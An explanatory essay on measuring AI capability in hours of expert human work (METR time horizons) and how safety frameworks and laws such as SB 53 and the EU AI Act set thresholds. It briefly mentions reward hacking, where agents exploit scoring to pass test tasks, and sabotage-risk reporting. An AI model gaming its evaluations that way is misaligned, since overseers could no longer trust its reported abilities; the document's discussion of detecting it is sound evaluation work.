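# Human expert task duration as a unit for AI capability thresholds

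## What does it mean to measure an AI system in hours of human work?

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a law or a company's safety policy requires the developer to act, for example by adding safeguards, reporting to a regulator or halting work on the model. Laws and policies tie duties to ability mainly because precautions that make sense for a very capable system would be wasted on a weak one. Many leading developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which capabilities the developer tests for and what it does when a model has them.

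A threshold is useful only if people can tell when a model has crossed it, and that can be hard even for experts with good access. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a report on the risks of its models, with a section on automated research and development. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an independent organisation that tests advanced models, reviewed that section using a private version of the report and a large amount of unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

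A numerical threshold would leave less room for argument, provided that it measured the right thing. Compute thresholds, which are already in use, count the floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) used to train a model. But two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ a good deal in what they can do. An alternative is to measure how many hours a skilled human would need for the tasks a system completes on its own. Whether a law or a safety framework should state its thresholds in such hours depends first on how people estimate them.

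### From a definition to a test

The human duration of a task is the working time a skilled person needs to complete it. A question that takes a programmer three seconds to answer is usually easier than a ten-minute repair, which is usually easier than a day-long project. Some long tasks are easy, such as copying out a telephone directory, but human duration puts very different tasks on one scale, in a familiar unit.

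Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, proposed such a scale for AI systems in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most of the mental work people do. Ngo thought it less and less fitting to treat AGI as a single threshold, and preferred a continuous spectrum. Ngo calls a system a "t-AGI" when the majority of experts, each allowed a working time of t, would do worse than the system at most kinds of mental work. A one-second AGI would have to beat people at quick trivia, recognising objects in pictures, or working out what happens when someone pushes a string. A one-minute AGI would have to beat them at answering questions about short passages of text. A one-month AGI, in Ngo's view, would have to beat them at writing large software applications, founding startups and making new scientific discoveries.

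Ngo proposed a definition, and METR turned the idea into a test in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025). A later version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), credits Ngo with the proposal and cites similar concepts in two 2020 reports by Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra.

METR's measure differs from Ngo's most in scope, as the word "Software" in the later title indicates. Ngo's scale covers most cognitive tasks, while METR's covers software work and some closely related research. Ngo also gives experts a fixed time and requires the system to do better than they do, whereas METR lets experts work until they finish the task and requires the system to pass only half of the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon therefore falls well short of a two-hour AGI, and Kwa and colleagues give the same caution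 about their own forecasts.

Kwa and colleagues built the measure because existing ones had problems. AI researchers mostly grade a model by the share of a test's questions it gets right, and that score means little outside the test. Test developers also tend to pick problems that are hard for current models but not for people, which skews the comparison with humans. And tests saturate quickly, meaning that models come to solve nearly all the tasks and the score no longer separates the strong ones. Kwa and colleagues wanted a measure that could place GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, on the same scale.

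METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, that the model should complete at a given success rate. The usual rate is 50%. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is several times shorter.

### Tasks, people and runs

The measurement starts with a task suite, a fixed collection of test tasks. The original suite had 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 varied software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven difficult problems in machine-learning research engineering, each rated at eight hours. The remaining 66 were new tasks that METR called SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), each a single step of a developer's work that takes between one and 30 seconds. These short tasks make it possible to measure older models. GPT-2 has a 50% horizon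 of about two seconds and would have scored zero on a suite that began at one minute.

One three-second task is to pick out which of four files is a shell script (a short program of system commands) from their names. A nine-minute task is to find a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, after working out the conversion rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for graphics chips, while keeping all its functions. Kwa and colleagues estimate that the shortest tasks somebody might pay for as separate projects take around an hour.

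Software scores every task automatically, so each one needs a clear criterion of success. METR also wants each task to be a single coherent piece of work. It explains on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the website where it keeps its current figures, that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one at the same time. The typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

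METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks while being timed. Each attempt is a human baseline. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours of work. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, compared with 236 of 249 on the very short SWAA tasks. The researchers themselves estimated the durations of 21 HCAST tasks that had no baseline.

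When several people succeeded at a task, its duration is the geometric mean of their times, excluding failed attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of one times four), while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean suits a scale on which ratios matter, and it limits how much one very slow worker can raise the figure. The RE-Bench tasks have no natural end point, because a person can always improve the result a little more, so METR fixed their duration at eight hours and measured the scores people had reached by about then.

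The models then attempt the same tasks. A language model by itself only produces text, so METR connects it to a scaffold, which is software that lets it act as an agent by giving it tools, memory and repeated turns. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task and recorded every run as a success or a failure. If a task is scored on a sliding scale, the agent passes by reaching a score that represents human performance. For HCAST, this is the target score that the human workers also had to reach, and for RE-Bench, it is the average score of the people who worked for seven to nine hours.

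The routine has changed a little since then. METR now tries out scaffolds on a separate small set of tasks, then makes six runs per task, or around a thousand runs per model. Software and human reviewers search the runs for reward hacking, in which the agent gets a passing score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, and METR corrects the results for any they find. The runs should take about a day, but things break, and the whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

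### The fitted curve

At this point METR has a long table. For every task it holds a human duration, and next to it the model's record of passes and failures. Success falls as duration grows, though not smoothly, and somewhere along the way the model goes from passing most of the time to failing most of the time. To find that place, METR fits a curve:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the human duration of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between zero and one. A computer searches for the h and β that best fit the model's record. (Kwa and colleagues write the formula with a plain logarithm. The choice of base changes the number for β and nothing else.)

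When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. With base-2 logarithms, the bracket gives the number of doublings between t and h. A task half as long as the horizon is one doubling below it, and a task a quarter as long is two below. Each doubling shifts the argument of σ by β.

For example, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as reported in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025). These two figures determine the slope, β. For σ(x) to equal 0.8, x must be ln 4, or about 1.386. The two horizons are log₂(137/25), or about 2.454, doublings apart, so β is 1.386/2.454, or about 0.565. This slope gives the following results for three task lengths.

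| Human duration of the task | Doublings below the horizon, log₂(h/t) | Times β | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3.19 | 1.80 | 86% |
| 1 hour | 1.19 | 0.67 | 66% |
| 8 hours | −1.81 | −1.02 | 26% |

The curve is shallow, so success falls gradually as tasks get longer. GPT-5 should complete about one in four eight-hour tasks, which are three and a half times as long as its 50% horizon, and fail about one in seven 15-minute tasks, which are a ninth as long as that horizon. Other models show a similar pattern. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between roughly 0.54 and 0.69.

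The method adapts item response theory, which psychologists use to score examinations. In an ordinary examination, a question's difficulty is estimated from how many candidates get it wrong, but METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans. This lets METR express the result in hours, but the result is only as good as the link between human time and difficulty for a machine. That link is fairly strong on METR's tasks. When Kwa and colleagues regressed the models' average success rate on the logarithm of human time, they got an R² of about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect fit. However, tasks with the same human duration still vary widely in difficulty for models, and there is a visible jump in success between the SWAA tasks and everything longer than a minute.

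The formula also assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by fitting a flexible curve to the relation between human time and difficulty. Difficulty for AI barely changed between two and 30 minutes of human time and was close to METR's straight line elsewhere. A model therefore gets from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A legal threshold of several hours would lie above this flat range, but short tasks would still have some effect on horizon estimates there, because METR fits one curve to all the tasks.

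Because the task suite is limited, h comes with a confidence interval, the range within which the true figure plausibly lies. METR computes it by bootstrapping, which estimates how much h might have differed with a different draw of tasks. A computer builds a new data set from the old one by randomly drawing families of related tasks, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks. It then fits the curve again and records the horizon. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The 95% confidence interval is the range left after removing the lowest and highest 2.5% of results.

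These intervals are wide. In a note on the limits of the method, METR gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the original paper's main authors wrote the note and said they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR has since enlarged the suite, which narrowed the intervals, but the bootstrap treats the human durations as exact. When ErnestScribbler (2026) let those vary as well, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the intervals grew by another 14%.

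Much of this error affects all models in the same way. If the suite contains tasks that are easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too high, but comparisons between models are less affected than the horizons themselves. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the rate at which horizons grow than in the horizon of any one model. A threshold depends on the less certain of these two measurements, because it compares one model's horizon with a fixed value.

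### What the figure does not mean

The hours in a model's "time horizon" are human hours, and they measure the difficulty of the task. Many people have taken the phrase to mean the length of time a model can work alone, a reading METR rejects. On the tasks they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they write in one go what a person would write in several attempts, and partly because they have less to look up. METR does not publish the agents' working times, which depend heavily on the set-up and on whose computers run the model. A model can therefore have a two-hour horizon without ever having worked for two hours, and leaving an agent running for a week does not show that it has a one-week horizon.

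A model with a ten-hour horizon can still fail often on shorter tasks, which a regulator or an employer could easily overlook. With the slope of GPT-5's curve, the predicted success rate on a task half as long as the horizon is 64%, so the model would fail more than one time in three. Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to spot, and METR's task suite is too small to measure a horizon at such rates.

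A model with a 50 percent success rate on tasks near its horizon can still be much more reliable on some of them than on others. METR looked at GPT-5's record on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 passed about a third of them on every run, failed about a third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about which task the model is given. Trying again may help with some tasks and is useless for others, and one can't tell from the horizon which are which.

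The test tasks are also tidier than most paid work. They come with full instructions and a goal that a computer can check, and they require no knowledge of colleagues' earlier decisions. METR suggests reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might be much faster. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources, and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length.

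In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the work of Epoch AI, the research group where Hong works. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI ability. None met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee. The result shows that a top capability ranking does not guarantee that someone can delegate work to a model without checking it. It does not show that the models are of little use in offices generally, because the tasks come from a single small organisation with demanding standards.

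A time horizon applies only to the kind of task on which METR measured it. A two-hour horizon on software tasks is a poor predictor of whether an AI system can do two hours of a lawyer's or a nurse's work, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

### The trend so far

In March 2025 the leading models had a 50% horizon of about an hour. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes that August, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. METR's first analysis, which covered models from 2019 to 2025, found that the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months (207 days, with an interval from 166 to 240). At that rate, an hour in March 2025 would have become about three hours by February 2026,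 when METR published its figure for Opus 4.6. After METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months, compared with roughly threefold a year before 2024. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities relevant to AI research were still growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

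## Which laws and safety frameworks already use human working time as a threshold?

Some developers have written human working time into their safety frameworks, while the best-known AI laws rely mainly on compute thresholds. Microsoft grades the autonomy of its models partly by how much human labour a task would take. From 2023 until early 2026, Anthropic used tasks that would take a person two to eight hours as a test. It now looks at whether AI could replace its research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

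### Microsoft's autonomy scale

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* grew out of voluntary safety commitments that Microsoft and 15 other AI developers made in May 2024, with support from governments around the world. Under the February 2026 version, Microsoft tracks five dangerous capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Microsoft has set four risk levels for each of the first three and is still working out how to assess the other two.

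Only the autonomy scale uses working time. For weapons and cyberattacks, Microsoft considers whom the model helps and how much. For example, a model reaches the high level for weapons if it meaningfully helps someone with a general science education make a known weapon. The autonomy levels are as follows.

| Level | What the model can do | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A few basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person under an hour | Microsoft may deploy it under its ordinary rules |
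| Medium | More complex tasks, including software tasks worth a few hours of human labour, but people must step in when complex errors arise or the environment changes | Microsoft may deploy it under its ordinary rules |
| High | A range of general tasks worth multiple days of human labour, including recovery from complex errors, or nearly all coding tasks at an expert's level | Further review and safeguards |
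| Critical | The whole process of AI research and development, at a fraction of the cost of human labour and much faster | Further review and safeguards |

Once a model is rated high on any scale, Microsoft must protect it against most criminal hacking groups and against insiders, with measures such as encrypting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and limiting who can reach them. Microsoft must also add safeguards until a new assessment lowers the rating to medium or low. If it can't reduce a risk enough, it promises to pause development and deployment. The difference between a few hours and several days of human work can therefore determine whether Microsoft may release a model as it stands.

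Microsoft calls these thresholds qualitative and says it chose them for their flexibility. The table doesn't specify a success rate or a task suite, and a model that can do a full day's work but not several days' work fits neither the medium nor the high description.

The choice of success rate makes a large difference for Claude Opus 4.6. Its 50% horizon is about 12 hours, or one and a half working days, which is more than "a few hours". If its 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, as is usual, that horizon is two or three hours, which fits the medium level well. METR's figure also covers only software, whereas the high level requires a range of general tasks (or nearly all coding tasks).

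The phrase "multiple days' worth" of labour is also ambiguous. It could mean that each task would take a person several days, or that the tasks add up to several days. On the second reading, a model could reach the high level by doing a few dozen one-hour tasks. METR excludes that reading for its own measure, and a law would have to exclude it too.

Microsoft switches from human working time to a result at the critical level, which it defines as the full automation of AI research. This is probably sensible, because a research programme isn't a single task that takes a known number of days, and the danger comes from how quickly better models would follow.

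The autonomy table is word for word the same in the first version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), from February 2025. Within about a year of that version, the 50% horizon of the leading models rose from about one hour to about 12 hours, which moved the best models from the border between the table's low and medium levels to somewhere near its high level.

Microsoft did change how it decides which models to examine. In 2025 it screened any model it expected to be among the most capable, and any model whose main training run took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations. Since 2026 it has screened models that fall under the AI laws of the EU, California and New York, along with models it has substantially retrained. The screening uses standard benchmarks in areas such as reasoning and software engineering. Microsoft excludes benchmarks on which the best models typically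 score 70% or more, so it has to keep replacing them. Only models that do well get the fuller assessment, which ends in a risk level.

Microsoft uses the laws' definitions to choose the models and human labour as the measure for grading them. A statute could also combine the two.

### Anthropic's two-to-eight-hour tasks

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September, to address risks of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter precautions at each higher level. One way for a model to reach the third level, ASL-3, was to show early signs of autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly the ability to get resources, copy itself and keep running without human help. According to the policy, the tasks used to test for this would take an expert two to eight hours.

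This early version of the policy named some placeholder tasks, which Anthropic later replaced with tasks it considered a better test of the two-to-eight-hour standard. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment before such a change. Any law with this kind of threshold would also need to replace its test tasks from time to time, so it would have to specify who may replace them and how.

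Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines a "checkpoint" partly by expert working time. A model reaches it if it can autonomously perform a wide range of advanced software engineering tasks that would take an expert in the field two to eight hours and that could lead towards self-replication or automated AI research. Anthropic had treated this ability as a trigger for stricter precautions until October 2024, when it made it a checkpoint instead.

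The checkpoint was a screening test for two more serious thresholds. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The higher one, AI R&D-5, was an acceleration of AI progress that Anthropic defined as two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate within one year. Anthropic reasoned that a model that can't handle a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks can't replace a researcher, so a model that failed the checkpoint had reached neither threshold.

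When a model passed the easier test, Anthropic had to start testing whether it had crossed the thresholds themselves, which the easier test didn't prove. Anthropic also had to publish an update on its progress and aim to have the ASL-3 security measures in place or nearly so. It only had to aim for those measures, whereas the 2023 policy had required stronger safeguards once a model reached ASL-3.

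Anthropic explained the change in the policy's changelog. It had adopted the original threshold to have something in place while it learned more about the threats. It had since concluded that the abilities, at the level it first had in mind, did not call for ASL-3 precautions.

A critic on LessWrong, in the discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, objected that the company had downgraded the threshold without explaining why, and that the new policy defined almost nothing in advance. The first complaint is only partly fair, since the changelog does give a reason, though with little evidence. The second is harder to answer. A threshold in hours is useful because outsiders can check whether a company has crossed it and then hold the company to its commitments. Anthropic kept the threshold but attached much weaker consequences to it.

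The remaining thresholds were closer to Anthropic's concerns but hard to test. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked. The checkpoint could hardly have helped by then, because a model with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours can do many two-to-eight-hour tasks. Anthropic published a separate report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, rather than rely on the threshold alone, and replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

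### Roles and research speed

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, does not use hours of human work in its threshold for automated research and development. Anthropic's models cross the threshold if they could fully replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five of what the people cost, or if AI progress has sped up dramatically, probably because of automated AI research.

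Anthropic defines a dramatic speed-up as double the normal rate of progress. In its example, developers normally use three times as much compute each year and their methods become three times as efficient, which makes a ninefold gain in one year and an 81-fold gain in two. The rate of progress has doubled if the 81-fold gain arrives in one year. Progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would have expected and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research caused a large part of the doubling, rather than, say, more staff or more computers.

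In the first version of the new policy, "doubling" in this definition could mean either twice as much progress or twice as much output per researcher. Researchers who get twice as much done may still have to wait for computers, so progress may not double. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant twice as much progress.

A more basic difficulty is that a speed-up may become visible only once it is under way. Anthropic tries to address this by counting a doubling it expects as well as one it observes, but expecting one requires judgement. The company also writes that it may make sense to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards. Human task duration would be an obvious candidate for an earlier threshold.

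OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also defined their thresholds for AI research by roles and speed. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reached the "high" level for AI self-improvement if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to a 2024 baseline. The "critical" level required either an AI agent better than human research scientists or a rate of progress, sustained for several months, at which a full model generation of improvement took one-fifth as long as in 2024.

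The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set separate levels for accelerating and automating AI development. A model reached the acceleration level if people had used it to speed up AI development substantially beyond historical rates. It reached the automation level if it could fully automate the work of any team at Google that tries to improve AI, at a roughly comparable cost.

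Definitions like these describe something a company's managers care about, and most readers have some idea of what a mid-career engineer does. However, a role includes many tasks of different lengths, and some, such as choosing what to work on or persuading colleagues, are hard to test. A company could therefore argue for a long time that its model still lacks some part of the job. A threshold in hours can avoid this dispute by listing tasks, but the list may omit the parts of the job that matter most.

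A threshold that is not defined in working hours can still have large effects. In August 2026 OpenAI saw preliminary evidence that its new model, Astra, might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it then allowed staff to run Astra only in research environments with higher security. In the following week, the computing power allocated to models of this class fell by a further 59% in the training work that OpenAI analysed. Researchers moved most of that computing power to other models.

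### OpenAI's research intern

In the same September 2026 report, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the goal it set the previous autumn of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

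OpenAI's definition uses the same unit as Microsoft's high level, and a similar amount of human working time. But it describes a company goal, not a capability threshold, so reaching it creates no duty to add safeguards, tell a regulator or stop. Microsoft's high level also describes models that work autonomously and recover from complex errors, while OpenAI's intern works under direction. A system could therefore meet OpenAI's definition and still fall short of Microsoft's high level, even if both companies counted hours in the same way.

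OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

Journalists can misread task-duration figures, and so could courts. The Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described tasks as taking the agents between four and eight hours, but in OpenAI's report the hours are an estimate of how long a human would need. Any statute that uses the unit would have to state in its definitions that it refers to human working time.

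In November OpenAI published new estimates that count only tasks completed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the following figures.

| Estimated human time | Success without intervention, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents were improving quickly, but in October they still failed to finish about two-thirds of the four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may have come from its researchers choosing better which tasks to delegate. It had also updated its method, so these figures are hard to compare with September's.

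The averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These results show that a law needs to define "autonomously". Microsoft's table leaves the word unclear, because a model at the medium level can complete tasks "autonomously" yet needs people to correct it when complex errors arise. A strict definition would count a task only if nobody helps after the first instruction. That is easy to check, but it treats a model that needs one short correction in a day's work the same as a model that needs constant supervision. A looser definition could allow limited human help, such as a few minutes for each hour of work that the model replaces. Someone would then have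 to record the help and decide whether approving a step counts the same as correcting a mistake.

Anthropic uses a looser definition in its own index. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it completed most of it from a broad prompt while people supervised. The index weights each task by the human working time involved, so a two-day task counts for more than a two-hour one, and it relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

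Anthropic's index isn't a threshold either, but it uses the unit differently. A time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can handle, while the index measures the share of all work the model has taken over. A rule could use either measure, but they can give different results. A model that does thousands of short jobs well could take over much of a company's work without being able to do a single long project.

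### What triggers duties in law

Company frameworks came before most of the legislation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. All three laws assign obligations based on compute, sometimes together with other criteria. The legislators did not adopt human working time from the company frameworks.

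The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on the developers of those with "systemic risk". These developers must test their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. As adopted, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

The European Commission can also add models below that line. It may consider factors such as how many businesses use the model, how it performs on benchmarks and how autonomous it is. The Commission could therefore cite a long time horizon as evidence, but the Act has no scale for autonomy, so no particular number of hours would be decisive.

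A Code of Practice from July 2025 helps developers comply with the Act. Signatories define risk tiers for their models, mostly by capability, and at least one tier must lie beyond what the current model can do. Each developer chooses its own tiers, so it could define one in hours of human working time. The Code also influenced developers' safety frameworks. After it was final, Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its list of tracked capabilities.

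California's SB 53, from September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Its main duties apply to developers that also have annual revenues above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same compute threshold.

A threshold based on human working time can gain legal force in California indirectly. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that includes the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk. If the framework sets a threshold at "multiple days" of human labour, the developer has a legal duty to act when a model reaches it. The developer can change the threshold if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

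A threshold in a company's best-known safety policy may not be enforceable in court. Anthropic, for example, calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and uses separate documents to address legal requirements, such as those in SB 53, where they differ from the policy.

Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has argued that the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind should become mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies to enforce them. These frameworks describe roles and research speed, so if a legislature adopted them as they are, a regulator would have to decide whether a model matches a mid-career engineer, or how fast AI would have advanced without the model.

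### Aguirre's proposal for a ban

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, has proposed much stricter rules. Aguirre argues in the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that the most dangerous systems combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with only one or two of these can be very useful and is easier to control. A program that predicts protein shapes, for example, is highly intelligent in its field but neither general nor autonomous.

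Aguirre's rules are stricter for systems that are strong in more of the three properties. A system strong in one faces light requirements, mostly when it is deployed. A system strong in two needs registration, independent audits and a documented argument that it is safe. If a system is strong in all three, its developer needs a government's approval before training it. Aguirre would also make developers of such systems strictly liable for harm, so they would have to pay even if nobody could show they had been careless.

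Aguirre proposes a compute limit that would ban any model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations, or running at more than 10²⁰ operations per second, until countries agree to lift it. Aguirre describes strong autonomy as carrying out tasks with many steps, or taking complex actions towards a goal, without much human oversight. This description sets no minimum task length, so a regulator would have to decide how many steps are enough.

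## Why might a lawmaker prefer hours of human work to other units?

A minimum task length would supply the number that Aguirre's definition of strong autonomy lacks. For example, a law could call a system strongly autonomous if it succeeds at least half the time on tasks that take a human expert 40 hours.

### A familiar unit on an open-ended scale

Legislators and judges know roughly what a skilled person can do in an hour, a day or a month, but few judges could say what 10²⁶ floating-point operations amount to. Courts already count hours of work when they decide lawyers' fees and overtime claims. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers from early 2026, recommends METR's time-horizon chart to anyone with time to follow only one indicator. Readers often misinterpreted that chart, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in Newsroom America's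 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A statute can reduce that risk by defining its terms.

The scale also covers a very wide range. Horizons have grown nearly 50,000-fold, from GPT-2's two seconds to the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported for the best public models in November 2026. A score that stops at 100% can't show growth like that. The essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* describes METR as hoping for an "omnibenchmark", a common measure for roughly any model on roughly any task.

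Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, use a simple model that shows why the two kinds of score behave so differently. Suppose a task consists of n independent steps, and the AI system gets each step wrong with probability ε. It completes the whole task with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The longest task it can complete at a success rate of q is then

n = ln q / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln q / ε

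Each time a system's error rate per step halves, its horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) doubles, but its test score rises by less as it nears 100%. With an error rate of 1% per step, the system completes 69-step tasks half the time. At 0.5%, it completes 138-step tasks half the time, but its score on a test of ten-step tasks rises only from 90% to 95%. Another halving raises that score to about 98%.

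This illustration can't be used to calculate horizons, because real tasks don't consist of independent steps with equal error rates. It also doesn't show that the open-ended measure is right for every purpose. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers who use AI agents. One has to check the code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes between checks, while the other wants to delegate the longest possible task. The first engineer will eventually see little difference between a good model and a better one, but the second will keep seeing improvements.

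The length of the tasks a model can complete matters a great deal to a regulator worried about models carrying out long projects unsupervised. If the worry is instead that a model can guide a novice through a few key steps towards a weapon, a longer horizon may add little, because most of the harm may become possible once the model does this reliably.

Hours can also mislead about the size of each advance. The step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 added about seven hours, more than all earlier progress combined. Because every doubling is an equal step on METR's curve, a law with several levels should space them by ratios, such as 10, 40 and 160 hours rather than 10, 20 and 30.

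### What a model can do and what it cost to train

A compute threshold uses the amount of training computation as a stand-in for ability, but developers need less computation to reach the same ability as training methods improve. In Anthropic's example of normal progress, methods become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in two years by one trained with about 1.1 × 10²⁵. The later model would fall well below California's threshold and only just above the European one. Developers can also improve results by letting a finished model use more computing power on each problem, which a count of training operations leaves out.

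A threshold in hours would apply to all developers, whatever they spent on training. This matters most for dangers that begin at a fixed level of ability. Fogelson and colleagues note that cheaper models with openly available weights have often matched expensive proprietary ones within a year. If only the richest developers can build a dangerous model today, many others may be able to do so later.

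The main advantage of compute is that a developer knows the figure before training starts, whereas nobody can measure a model's time horizon until the model exists. In its *Response to Request for Information* (2025), a submission to the US government, METR suggested that the government prepare to require reports and outside oversight above some threshold of scale, and tighter security and other protections above some threshold of capability. This division is sensible because reporting is cheap and has to begin early, while strong security is expensive and unnecessary for a large but weak model.

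### How much warning the trend gives

A steady trend would let a regulator estimate when models will reach a threshold. Suppose a law imposes duties at a 50% horizon of one working month, or 167 hours (a 2,000-hour working year divided by 12). The remaining time is

months of warning = doubling time × log₂(threshold / current horizon)

The horizon has to grow from 27 hours by a factor of 6.2, which is 2.6 doublings. This takes about 9.5 months at the current doubling time of about 3.6 months. It would take 18 months at METR's first estimate of the doubling time, which was seven months.

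A legislature that wants a year's notice could also work backwards to find the horizon at which it should start preparing. The table gives both results and includes a two-month doubling time as a hypothetical case.

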